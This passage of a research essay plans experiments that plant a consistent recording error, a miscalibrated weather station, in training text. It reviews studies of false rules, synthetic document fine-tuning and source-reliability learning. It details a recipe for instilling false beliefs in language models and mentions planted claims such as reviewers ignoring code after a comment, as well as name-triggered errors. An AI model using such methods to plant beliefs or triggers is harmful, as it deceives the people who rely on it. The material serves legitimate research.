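Krestnikov also tried substitution in ordinary prose by changing some of the names in Wikipedia paragraphs. The replacement was either a random name of the same type or a fixed false name for each original name. Half of the paragraphs were correct. Krestnikov tested the models on 2,000 pairs of paragraphs they had not seen.

With consistent substitution, the smallest models preferred the correct paragraph in 48.7% of pairs, and the 86-million-parameter models did so in 45.9%. A model that only copied the frequencies would score 50%, so the models showed no preference for the real names.

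The result for random substitution looks much better, at about 70%, but Krestnikov declines to interpret it because there are so many possible false names that each one is rare. A model that only copied frequencies would therefore give the real name a higher probability in nearly every pair. Adding up the probabilities of all the false versions doesn't solve the problem. Paragraphs with a single name to replace had 2,764 false versions on average, and even models trained only on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct version just 2% to 6% of the total probability, when a useful measure would have put them near 100%. These small models hadn't learned most of the facts, so thousands of slightly plausible names together outweighed the right one.

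An experimenter who plants a scribe's errors can avoid this by inventing the names and keeping the list of possible replacements short, perhaps five or ten. The experimenter could then check the measure by first testing a model trained on the correct version of the chronicle.

### How often the error should occur

When the false rule is consistent, its frequency matters a great deal. Krestnikov measured this in a simpler set-up in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The models had 3.5 million parameters:

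| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Pairs in which the model prefers the false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 70% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 90.4% |

Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. The percentages are shares of problems, though, not probabilities. A model that exactly reproduced a 40/60 split of true and false answers would assign the false answer a probability of 60% on every problem, so it would prefer that answer in 100% of pairs. These small models estimate the split less precisely, which probably explains why their preference grows gradually.

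Random errors behave differently when they are in the majority. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one correct solution per problem and one, two or four random wrong ones. Copying the frequencies would give the correct answer a share of 50%, 33% and 20%, but its share was 56%, 45% and 36%. Some of the excess came from differences in length. On problems with answers of equal length, the 36% fell to 31%, which is still above 20%. Each figure comes from only two training runs.

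A model's answers about the hill station may therefore depend mainly on how many documents repeat the faulty reading, which is a good reason to put the faulty weather station in the majority. Suppose four in five newspaper articles take their temperatures from station A, which reads 3 °C high, and one in five from station B, which is correct. The diary's notes about the pond support B. A model that only counts articles will give A's value when asked how cold it was, so an answer that matches B is evidence that the model has used something besides the count. If B were in the majority, the same answer would be weak evidence of this. A second corpus with the same articles but no mention of the pond would show how much of the effect comes from the pond.

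Varying the number of documents that quote A is better than varying how often A is wrong. If A read 3 °C high on a random 80% of days, the error would no longer be systematic, and even the exact air temperature would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each entry. If the experimenter wants A to be right on some days, the text should indicate which ones, as the notes about sunshine do.

### When evidence contradicts the false rule

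The hill station experiment relies on independent evidence to weigh against the faulty recorder. An earlier version of Krestnikov's study used a similar approach, with a discouraging result. After some of the problems, the text reported the result of counting the objects. For 10 × 5, for example, the false rule predicted 40 items, but the count was 50.

These reports barely helped. Even when they accompanied half of the problems, the difference in loss between wrong and correct solutions stayed below 0.001, compared with 0.0115 for random errors. Krestnikov also trained models on data that added an explanation or a correction to each mismatch. On problems without any reported counts, those models preferred the correct solution in only 48% to 50% of pairs.

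Krestnikov's explanation is that the mismatches were also regular. The false rule always gives an answer that is too low by exactly *a*, so a model can learn the size of the mismatch as one more pattern without changing how it multiplies. The pond example has the same weakness, since a model can memorize which of A's readings go with ice.

A different kind of check worked better. In what Krestnikov calls chained tasks, the solution goes on to use its own result. It might carry out a series of operations and then undo them one by one, or solve an equation and substitute the answer back in. A correct solution checks out exactly, while a false one leaves a remainder that is hard to predict from one problem to the next. With these checks, 3.5-million-parameter models preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% for the ordinary false rule. When Krestnikov removed the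 checking step from the same tasks, the figure was 44.3%.

The effect varied by task. Checking by undoing the arithmetic gave 96%, but a task about the slope of a curve gave only 35%, apparently because the check was an approximation and its error hid the mistake. The overall preference was also weaker in larger models, at 60.5% for the model with 86 million parameters. Krestnikov advises against treating this as a trend, since the study measured only pair accuracy here, which tends to exaggerate the effect more in small models.

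This suggests that the farmer's diary could also record how many hours the water in the trough took to freeze and how deep it was. Freezing time depends on depth as well as cold, so the disagreement between the diary and A's log would vary from night to night. A single offset would explain all of these disagreements, while a model that didn't infer the offset would need many separate patterns to fit them. As far as is known, nobody has tried this, and a weather diary may be too different from arithmetic for the result to carry over.

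### What the revision withdrew

In earlier versions of the study, Krestnikov drew a bolder conclusion, the Compression–Consistency Principle, which holds that training favors whichever account of the data is shortest to describe. On this view, training favors correct answers over random errors because one rule covers every correct answer, whereas the model has to memorize each error separately. A consistent false rule is as short as the correct one, so training doesn't favor the correct rule over it.

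One experiment seemed to support this strongly. Krestnikov gave the generator several false rules and had it choose among them at random. With a single false rule, the smallest models preferred the correct answer in 46.6% of pairs. This rose to 77.6% with two rules and 88.3% with ten. Adding rules made the false system longer to describe, and the models seemed to favor it less.

But splitting the wrong answers among several false rules would produce the same rise. With two false rules, a model that copies frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 25% to each false one, so the correct answer wins every pairwise comparison. When Krestnikov added the false answers together, the correct answer's share stayed flat or fell. It also stayed flat or fell in another experiment designed to test the role of compression. In the current version of the paper, Krestnikov treats both experiments as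 negative controls and describes compression as the motivation for the work, not as a mechanism it has measured.

The earlier versions also reported that even the smallest models preferred correct answers to random errors, in 83% of pairs, and that the preference held even when nine in ten solutions were wrong. The current version no longer accepts either result as evidence of a preference. The results for a single consistent false rule hold up much better, because there is only one possible wrong answer and so the probability of an error isn't split among several.

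### What remains untested

Krestnikov's study is a preprint by one author. It includes more than 500 training runs, and its code and results are public, but its models are small, and the largest were trained on only about 44% of their corpus. Most of the evidence also comes from formal mathematics. To test something closer to ordinary language, Krestnikov invented a world with 50 entities and 15 rules governing their behaviour. The smallest models preferred the correct description in 57.7% of pairs when the errors were random and 46.6% when they were consistent. Part of the 57.7% may again come from splitting.

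The corpus also mixes correct and false solutions without linking the false ones to a particular instrument or person. Someone who asks the model what 10 × 5 is therefore can't specify whether they want the true answer or the answer a certain source would give. A model that has learned the correct rule but splits its predictions evenly would look the same as one that treats the two rules as equally good. The study can't separate reproduction from double representation, because that would require giving the model some way to recognize the source of each record.

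The truth may also be easier to learn in mathematics than in a weather log. A model that has seen enough correct multiplications can work out a new one, but no rule gives the temperature on a particular January night.

### The search for a direct test

A search found no experiments that plant a biased instrument or a consistently mistaken scribe in narrative documents, although such work may exist. In the closest study it found, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model from scratch on lines that each contain an agent's name followed by an equation with an invented operator. Each operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random to count as true. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the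 time. An untruthful agent therefore resembles a scribe who makes the same error at least 80% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the model would extend an agent's habits to an operator that agent had not used in training. Three agents used all four operators in the training data, and four others used only three. The model had to predict what those four would write with the remaining operator. When two of the first three agents were always truthful and the third was always untruthful, the model predicted the true meaning for a truthful agent and the false meaning for an untruthful one. When each of the three was truthful about a different pair of operators, the model's predictions followed no such pattern. In one case it predicted false answers from the most truthful agent, because the training agent most similar to that one used the false meaning of the operator.

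There was also some evidence that the model represented both the true and the false answer internally. Before the model wrote an answer, a probe (a simple classifier trained on its internal activations) recovered the true answer at least 91% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever agent the line named. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse, at no more than 48% and 25%.

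However, "true" means very little in this experiment, because swapping the true and false meanings of every operator would not change any equation in the corpus. The model can learn which agents agree with one another but not which are right, since nothing in the corpus corresponds to the pond. The experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent source's habits and can hold two answers at once. A model would need both abilities to represent both an event and its record. Whether it can also tell which of the two is the event remains open.

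*Taken out of context* (2023) used ordinary sentences. In one experiment, two fictitious publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of the same invented chatbots. Other descriptions, with no publication attached, agreed with one of the two, and the trained models learned to give the answers of that more reliable publication. But the unreliable publication's errors followed no fixed rule, so they couldn't be predicted from the truth about a chatbot. The experiment is therefore about learning which source to trust, not about learning a recorder's error.

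Many other researchers plant false information in training documents, usually as separate claims. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents about five false facts, including bad advice on baking cakes and an invented history of a vote on abortion in Kansas. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a larger collection and also tests claims such as "Kuching is a province of Taiwan." Such experiments can show whether a model accepts a falsehood, but no rule connects the false claim about cakes with the one about Kansas. A model that has learned both cannot work out what the same source would report about a new event, unlike a model that has learned the thermometer's offset, which can do so for any night in the valley.

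## Writing the documents and training the model

An experimenter can train a small model from scratch, using only a corpus that contains the error. Another option is to fine-tune a large model, already trained on much of the internet, with documents about the valley. The choice affects what the documents must contain, because a small model has to learn everything from them, including what ice is.

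### From scratch or fine-tuned

If a small model correctly answers that the January night was at −1 °C, the experimenter knows that it either learned this from the corpus or guessed. Small models also take little enough compute to train many times, as Krestnikov did with contradictory mathematics. But the corpus has to teach the model English, subtraction, the fact that ponds freeze at 0 °C, and how people answer questions. The example questions and answers should come from places where every recorder is accurate, because an example about station A would train the model to answer with either the log or the weather. A small model may also reproduce the error only because it is too small to do anything else.

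A large model has already learned about ponds and badly calibrated thermometers, so it can use a report of ice at 2 °C as early as the first document. But if the events are real, it may also have learned what happened. Inventing the valley mostly solves this problem, though the model will still have learned that weather stations are usually right, which favors A before training on these documents starts.

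The small model is suited to testing whether training on records is enough, by itself, to make a model infer the events behind them, and the large one to testing whether a model with ordinary knowledge would detect a faulty recorder. If the fine-tuned large model only reproduces the records, training on records could still be enough to produce inference, because fine-tuning is very short compared with pretraining.

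### The recipe for a false claim

The most developed way to teach a large model something false is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents that all take a claim as true, and the experimenter trains another model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the recipe, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it. One of their claims is that cakes bake best at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The steps are:

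1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background, supporting reasons and consequences, and settles questions that the claim leaves open. (If gravity followed an inverse cube law, would the year still be the same length?)
2. Have a language model reduce the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have it list types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles.
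4. Turn each type into several specific ideas for documents.
5. Write the documents, which average about 500 tokens each.
6. Have the model criticize and revise each one.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used a small commercial model to produce 40,000 documents in this way, about 20 million tokens, for roughly $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra ones.

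The training data includes web pages because a model trained only on the synthetic documents brings up their subject too often. One such model, which had learned a false story about a drug for a nerve disease, mentioned the drug when a user asked how the FDA evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases. Slocum and colleagues reduced such mentions further by starting every synthetic document with the same short marker and leaving the marker out of the loss. The model then learns to write about the claim after the marker, and does so less often when the marker is absent. When asked about the claim, it still answers in line with the documents.

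In the valley, the marker should go on every synthetic document, including those that quote B. If only A's documents had it, it would identify the faulty station. The experimenter should try the log-continuation test both with and without the marker, since the model will have seen the marker on every log page.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the model's acceptance of a claim. They later found a bug: the model that wrote the drafts had never received the description of the invented world. Some drafts therefore contradicted the description or even stated the true fact, and revision was correcting them. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. The same mistake can easily spoil a planted error, because a writing model that hasn't been given the log's intended contents will tend to write what is normally true.

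### How well the false claims took hold

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. They wanted to know whether a model would use a claim in related tasks, stick to it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents true claims.

| Grade | Example | Could a strict probe detect the false claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
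| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Two of five |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The trained models used the claims in related tasks. For example, a model trained on the cake documents could apply the false temperature when writing code for an oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. This worked for every grade of claim except the egregious one, where results were less consistent. The claims also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every training document was in English. The scores cover only clear answers, because another language model judged the answers and dropped the ambiguous ones. The scores for recent events also need some caution, because Slocum and colleagues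 had chosen surprising true events, and the false versions were often more plausible to the original model before any training.

The trained models also kept agreeing with most claims when challenged directly. Telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles lowered its agreement only slightly. In four-turn debates, a second model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth, but the trained models usually kept to the claim or argued back. In tests of six claims on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, no method of extending the reasoning consistently reduced agreement, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

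Putting the claim in the model's instructions had much weaker effects. Prompted models used it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. A third method, which edits the numbers that store a particular fact, performed badly throughout.

The egregious claims are the most relevant to the hill station. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it picked the real one when shown descriptions of both and asked which was more likely. Slocum and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama. This looks a lot like double representation, but these models had learned the true law in pretraining, while the model in the valley has to work out the truth from the same corpus that contains the error.

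For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted claims. The probe classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, again with the egregious claims as the main exception. It gave similar results for prompted models, whose agreement with the claims dropped sharply under pressure, so passing this probe is not strong evidence that a claim is deeply embedded in a model.

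For the stricter probe in the table, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, and added 20 facts that it already knew. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 facts and tested each probe on the one left out. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they identified, because the probes relied partly on features linked to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do.

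*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results and argues that language models have a collection of belief-like habits rather than crisp beliefs that a test can check. The valley experiment needs only the model's answers to two kinds of request, which may differ, so it doesn't have to establish what the model believes.

### What the method depends on

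Slocum and colleagues rewrote the same documents in various ways to see which features matter. Consistency with the invented world and clear statement of the claim mattered a great deal, while realism mattered much less. Llama learned the claims even though it rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written.

The apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. Replacing every person and institution with a famous one, a fictional one or none at all left the results about the same, although removing technical language weakened them on some tests. All of these documents agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one, as it must with stations A and B. The result therefore doesn't show that models ignore reliability. For the valley, it suggests only that describing station B's director as distinguished is unlikely to have much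 effect.

On direct questions, training on 40,000 paraphrases of the world description worked about as well as training on 40,000 varied documents. The varied documents did much better on questions about distant consequences of the claim. Since the valley experiment relies on consequences such as ice and closed flowers, its corpus needs many kinds of document, not just near-identical log pages.

Instilling a claim typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious claims took more. For plausible claims, repeating a few thousand documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. For the implausible claim that human reviewers ignore any code following a certain comment, repeating the smaller set reduced agreement with the claim from 80% to 50%.

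In one test, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed which parts were false. Surprisingly, neither version did much to keep models from believing the claims, except when the claims were egregious. If this result also holds for recording errors, a note in the corpus that station A reads too high might not stop a model from giving A's readings as the temperature.

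Instructions to pretend had a much larger effect. When the training texts were conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true, it stopped asserting the claim as soon as the instructions were removed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary answers alone. So fine-tuning can attach a false statement to one context without spreading it to others, which double representation requires. But that context was an explicit instruction, and a page of A's log contains none.

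Across three families of open models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, agreement with the false claims stayed level or rose with model size. These models are now several generations old, and Slocum and colleagues warn that more capable ones may behave differently.

### Claims placed in the prompt

Teaching a model a new claim normally requires another training run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to train one model that accepts whatever claim appears in a marked place in its prompt. Each training document follows a prompt containing the claim it supports, and the corpus covers thousands of claims. The experiments tested the models on claims that were not in the training corpus.

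The measure was the share of answers that acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this share rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The trained models gave in to pushback more readily than models trained on a single claim. The method worked less well on a larger model with 27 billion parameters, which acted on the claim about 90% of the time but did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of answers.

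In this work, "according to the facts provided" counts as a failure, but in the valley it would be a good sign. A model that answers "the log gives 2 °C" rather than "it was 2 °C" has distinguished the recorded temperature from the actual one. A further stage of training rewarded the models for never naming their source, and anyone studying planted errors should avoid that kind of training.

An experimenter could still use the method to check quickly whether a model can subtract the error when the prompt says that A reads 3 °C high. That wouldn't show that the model can infer the fault from documents, since the prompt states it.

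In the same experiments, ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on a single claim also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up mineral. The valley is invented, so an experimenter should also ask the trained model about real places, to check that odd answers about the weather don't come from more general damage.

### True of the record, false of the event

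An experimenter could use the recipe unchanged to teach a model that the January night was at 2 °C. But without evidence in the corpus against that figure, the experimenter would learn little from seeing the model repeat it.

A misrecording is harder to write about, because "the log gives 2 °C" must be true while "it was 2 °C" is false. The description of the valley has to contain each day's air temperature, each day's log entry, and the rule that connects them. The documents can then quote the log and mention the ice, but those about station A must never state the air temperature or the rule. They should also say "station A recorded 2 °C" rather than "it was 2 °C", because the second wording would directly train the model to give the wrong answer to the question about the event.

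All the documents fit together for a reader who knows about A's offset, but to anyone else some look mistaken, such as one that reports ice on the pond at 2 °C. A revising model told to make the documents consistent would probably remove the ice or lower the reading, and either change would destroy evidence the experiment depends on. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a final editing pass to delete hedging and any allusion to the true fact. In the valley, the ice is such an allusion, so the editing pass would have to keep it.

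The error should also be much easier to learn than the truth behind it. A's readings are plausible numbers about a place that is new to the model, like the recent events that Slocum and colleagues planted successfully. The offset appears nowhere in the text, so the model can learn it only by comparing documents.

### A corpus for the valley

The standard 40,000 documents are enough for a first attempt. In this plan, four in five of them quote station A and the rest quote station B:

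| Days | Documents per day | Station quoted | Total documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ordinary days | 5 | A in four, B in one | 20,000 |
| 32 memorable days | 500 | A | 16,000 |
| 8 memorable days | 500 | B | 4,000 |
| 400 test days | 0 | None | 0 |

The model learns the relation between the stations and the weather from the ordinary days. A program draws each day's temperature from −8 to 10 °C, with all 19 whole numbers equally likely. In half of the documents, a statement of whether the pond froze follows the reading, so the model has the reading in its context when it predicts the ice. If the reading and the ice were in separate documents, the model would have to recall the reading from memory before it could learn anything from the ice.

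About 1,260 of these documents report ice on a day when A logged 1, 2 or 3, which is the evidence against A.

The memorable days test what the model says about an event it has read about, such as a wedding or a barn fire. The documents for these days mention nothing that depends on the temperature, so the model has only A's reading and whatever it has learned about A. The eight days with readings from B show whether the model has learned to subtract three from every reading rather than only from A's.

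Five hundred documents may not be enough for the model to memorize a reading. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands, though most of their claims had to replace something the model already knew. Researchers can settle this in a pilot run by asking the model which reading appears in the log for the wedding day. If the model can't recall the logged reading, asking it about the event is pointless. The simplest remedy to try first is training on the same documents several times.

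None of the documents mention the test days. The experimenter puts a page of A's log for those days in the prompt and asks about the weather, so the model needs to remember only the rule. Some of the test days are at −9 or −10 °C, colder than anything in the corpus. The valley flower replaces the burst pipes as the withheld combination. It appears only in documents that quote B, and the experimenter later asks about it with a page of A's log in the prompt.

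### Keeping the writing model from correcting the error

A writing model given "2 °C" and "ice on the pond" in its instructions may change the number, explain the ice away or remark on how strange it is. The safest precaution is to leave the number out of the instructions. They include the date, the station's name, the state of the pond and a description of the valley that doesn't mention the fault. The model leaves a blank for the reading, which a program then fills in from a table.

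Mistakes will still get through, so a program should check every finished document:

- **Readings.** Every temperature must match the table for that station and date. In a document about A, a value three degrees below A's entry means that the writing model has put in the truth.
- **Mentions of the fault.** The program should search for words such as "faulty", "calibrated", "actually" and "too high", and for phrases that excuse the ice, such as "despite the mild reading".
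- **Expressions of surprise.** Synthetic documents tend to contain too many of these. If they are more common on days when the pond and A's log disagree, the model could learn from the tone instead of the temperature.
- **Withheld combinations.** No document that quotes A may mention the flower.
- **Unfinished text.** Blanks and placeholders should be gone, and each document should end with a complete sentence. A reader of Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) found many documents breaking off in mid-sentence after 200 to 300 words, and traced the fault to a setting for the output format.

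A word search will miss a subtle hint, so someone who knows the rule should also read a few hundred documents, or have a second language model do it.

Deleting the documents that fail would probably leave a corpus with many ordinary frosts and little evidence against A. Most of the failures will probably be about days with ice at 1, 2 or 3 °C, because those days conflict with the patterns a writing model has learned. The program should count the surviving documents at each temperature and have the model write the missing ones again.

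### Comparison runs

Suppose that the trained model says the wedding day was 3 °C colder than A's log. Before crediting it with having inferred the offset, the experimenter needs to know what it would have said under other conditions:

| Run | What changes | Expected answer about a day with only A's reading |
|---|---|---|
| No error | A logs the air temperature | A's reading |
| Random error | A logs 3 °C too high or 3 °C too low by chance | Close to A's reading on average |
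| No independent evidence | Sentences about the pond and flower give way to others unrelated to temperature | A's reading |
| Untrained model | The original model gets the same questions | A's reading on test days and a guess on memorable days |

The run without an error shows whether the model can do the task. If it can't recall an accurate station's readings or answer simple questions about them, its answers about a faulty station mean little.

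The random run has no offset to learn, so a model that subtracts three here didn't learn to do so from A's errors. It may have learned to treat warm readings in general as too high, perhaps because the documents describe the valley as cold.

The run without independent evidence is the most important. It keeps both stations, so if the model still favors B, either the checks missed a hint or the model favors B for a reason unrelated to the weather. Only the increase in this preference from this run to the main run counts as evidence that the model used the pond.

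Before fine-tuning, the model has never read about the wedding, but it can answer questions about the test days from the log page in the prompt. The experimenter should also give the model a few dozen of the training documents in the prompt. If it still can't work out A's offset, its failure after fine-tuning may reflect a lack of ability rather than how training treats errors. A small model trained from scratch produces only gibberish before training, so the training run without the planted error has to serve as the baseline.

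An experimenter who leaves blanks for the readings can use the same documents for the main run, the run without an error and the random run, changing only the numbers. Any difference between the resulting models then comes from the numbers or from chance. To measure the part due to chance, the experimenter should repeat every run at least three times, shuffling the documents differently each time.

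## Letting the model see who made each record

Suppose an experimenter deletes the station names from the valley corpus, so that each document gives only a temperature. Four in five of the temperatures still come from station A and are 3 °C too high, while the rest come from station B and are correct. When a document gives 2 °C, the best a model can do is assign an 80% probability to an air temperature of −1 °C and 20% to 2 °C. If it must choose one, its best answer is −1 °C, which is wrong for every document that quoted B.

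A model can therefore confine an error to one recorder only if something in the text identifies that recorder, whether a label or some other detail. For example, if a document gives 2 °C and mentions ice on the pond, a reader who has worked out A's offset can tell that the reading came from A, because the pond has no ice whenever B logs 2 °C. But most documents contain no such clue.

Using the station names lowers a model's training loss slightly. Without them, even a perfect model can't be sure whether the pond froze when the reading is 1, 2 or 3 °C, since there is ice if A made the record and open water if B did. This affects about 16% of the statements about the pond and adds 0.72 bits of loss each time, or about 0.11 bits per statement averaged over all of them. A perfect model that sees the names avoids this loss.

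### Ways to mark a recorder

A *source tag* is a name or string in a document that identifies its recorder. It is separate from the short marker that opens every synthetic document, which is the same for both stations. An experimenter could identify the station in at least four ways:

| Marking | How a document might give the reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | "Wedding day, kqzvtw, 2 °C" | Nothing tells the model that the string stands for a source |
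| Name | "Wedding day, Harrow Hill, 2 °C" | The model may already favor some kinds of name |
| Style | One station always writes "+2.0 C", the other "2 °C" | The model has to notice the difference |
| Full statement | "On the wedding day, Harrow Hill recorded 2 °C" | The word "recorded" may hint that the reading could be wrong |

A random string has no meaning from pretraining, so any difference in how the model treats two such strings must come from the new corpus or from chance. A name is more natural, and researchers have trained models to make mistakes only when a certain name appears in the prompt. A name can therefore be enough to trigger errors when the training examples demonstrate them directly.

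Marking the source by style alone is closest to ordinary text, where authors often don't identify themselves, but style is hard to control. A person's question also has a style, and if that style resembles one station's documents, the model may answer as that station would. The full statement that Harrow Hill recorded 2 °C is the only option that remains true when the reading is wrong.

With any of these markings, the experimenter should swap the two stations' tags in half of the runs. If the model favors the same tag whichever thermometer it is paired with, the preference comes from something the model learned before it was trained on this corpus.

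### Learning which tag to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that models can learn how reliable a random tag is. The experiment used 4,000 famous people, most of whom were given made-up aliases. Each definition in the corpus consists of a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" has the tag "qwerty" and means that xyz is Cleopatra. Separate documents contain questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (she was a queen).

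In the first of two training stages, the model read definitions of 2,000 people, with one tag on the definitions for half of them and a different tag on the rest. It also read questions and answers about all of them. The answers always matched the definitions with the first tag and never matched those with the second. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify abc as Socrates, while the answer to where abc lived was the United Kingdom.

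In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. Some definitions had the reliable tag, some had the unreliable one, and some had a third tag that the model had never seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. The two familiar tags differed only in how reliable their definitions had been in the first stage.

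Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people into groups. Each run took about six hours on one graphics processor, so an experimenter with a modest budget could afford a similar number of runs.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases that had been defined with the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded this difference. Training loss was practically the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training in the first stage changed how the model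 learned from new text in the second.

They also asked more direct questions, such as "What is the name of xyz?" The model did worse on these overall, but the gap between the two tags was wider. It did best on aliases defined with the third tag, which had no record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did best on aliases defined with the reliable tag.

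So the gap between two tags doesn't show that the model relies on the better one more than it would on an unfamiliar one. In the valley, an experimenter who compares only stations A and B can't tell whether the model has come to rely more on B or less on A. A third station would help if the corpus included its readings but nothing that confirmed or contradicted them.

### What the effect depends on

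The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since a model has to know that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom before it can notice that the definition is wrong. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. They count T5-3B as a replication too, but are more doubtful in their appendix because the model's accuracy was falling during training.

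The gap also grew with the difference in the tags' reliability. When both tags were right half of the time, the model treated them alike. When one was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model adopted the reliable tag's few wrong alias definitions more readily than the unreliable tag's few correct ones, even though the questions in the corpus contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones. In the valley, a model might learn from many accurate days that a station is reliable, and then accept its reading on the one day when the pond shows it to be wrong.

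The effect also appears without pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model from scratch on a task in which each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the model had to answer whether that number was in a list. Across 50 runs, the effect was weak but statistically clear. When they added more training questions about each alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, but the definitions no longer made any difference.

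There can therefore be too much independent evidence. If the valley's documents described the pond, the trough and the flowers every day, a model could learn each day's weather from them and ignore both stations. This problem doesn't arise on the memorable days because their documents mention nothing that depends on the temperature.

Why the effect occurs is still unclear. One explanation is that learning a definition with the reliable tag also moves the model towards the right answers to questions about the same alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared how training on a new definition and training on the questions would each change the model's parameters after the first stage. The two changes were more alike in direction, as measured by the angle between them, when the definition had the reliable tag. But the distance between them showed either no difference or the opposite pattern.

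The explanation also predicts a weaker effect when each update averages over more documents. The effect did weaken, and it practically disappeared when each update used the whole corpus. But the models also performed worse in general under those conditions, so the result doesn't settle whether the explanation is right. An experimenter who trains with very large batches could miss the effect, either because the averaging weakens it or because the models perform worse overall.

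### Remembering which station it was

To correct the wedding-day reading, a model has to recall both that the log gave 2 °C and that the log was A's. Without knowing whose log it was, the model can't determine whether to subtract anything.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found evidence that a model can lose this information. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations as it read a question about an alias, which tag the alias's definition had used. The probe failed when definitions had the usual order (tag, alias, name), but succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second. With the usual order, the tag had affected how much the model learned from the definition, but the model apparently didn't retrieve the tag when it answered.

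Of the six possible orders, only the two that put the name last produced the effect on direct questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect this with the *reversal curse*, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail to learn "B is A". In an example from *Taken out of context*, a model trained on a sentence stating that Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014 did not complete "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called" with his name.

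The valley's documents should therefore usually give the day first, then the station and then the reading, as in "On the day of the wedding, Harrow Hill recorded 2 °C." A log with the station's name at the top of the page and the dates below it uses the order in which the probe failed. Before asking about the weather, the experimenter should check that the model can name the station that made a reading it has memorized. If it can't, it may fail to subtract 3 °C even if it has learned the offset.

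### Distrusting a station and correcting it

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, a model could do no better than ignore the definitions marked with the unreliable tag. The false definition of abc as Socrates doesn't help a model work out who abc is, because no rule connects the false name with the right one. Station A's readings are also always wrong, but a model can correct them by subtracting 3 °C.

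*Discounting* a source means giving its records less weight. *Inverting* its error means applying the rule backwards to recover the event. The two can look alike. In the planned corpus the average air temperature is 1 °C, so a model that half trusts A would answer halfway between A's reading and 1 °C:

| A logs | True air temperature | Answer after discounting by half | Answer after subtracting 3 °C |
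|---|---|---|---|
| 9 °C | 6 °C | 5 °C | 6 °C |
| 2 °C | −1 °C | 1.5 °C | −1 °C |
| −6 °C | −9 °C | −2.5 °C | −9 °C |

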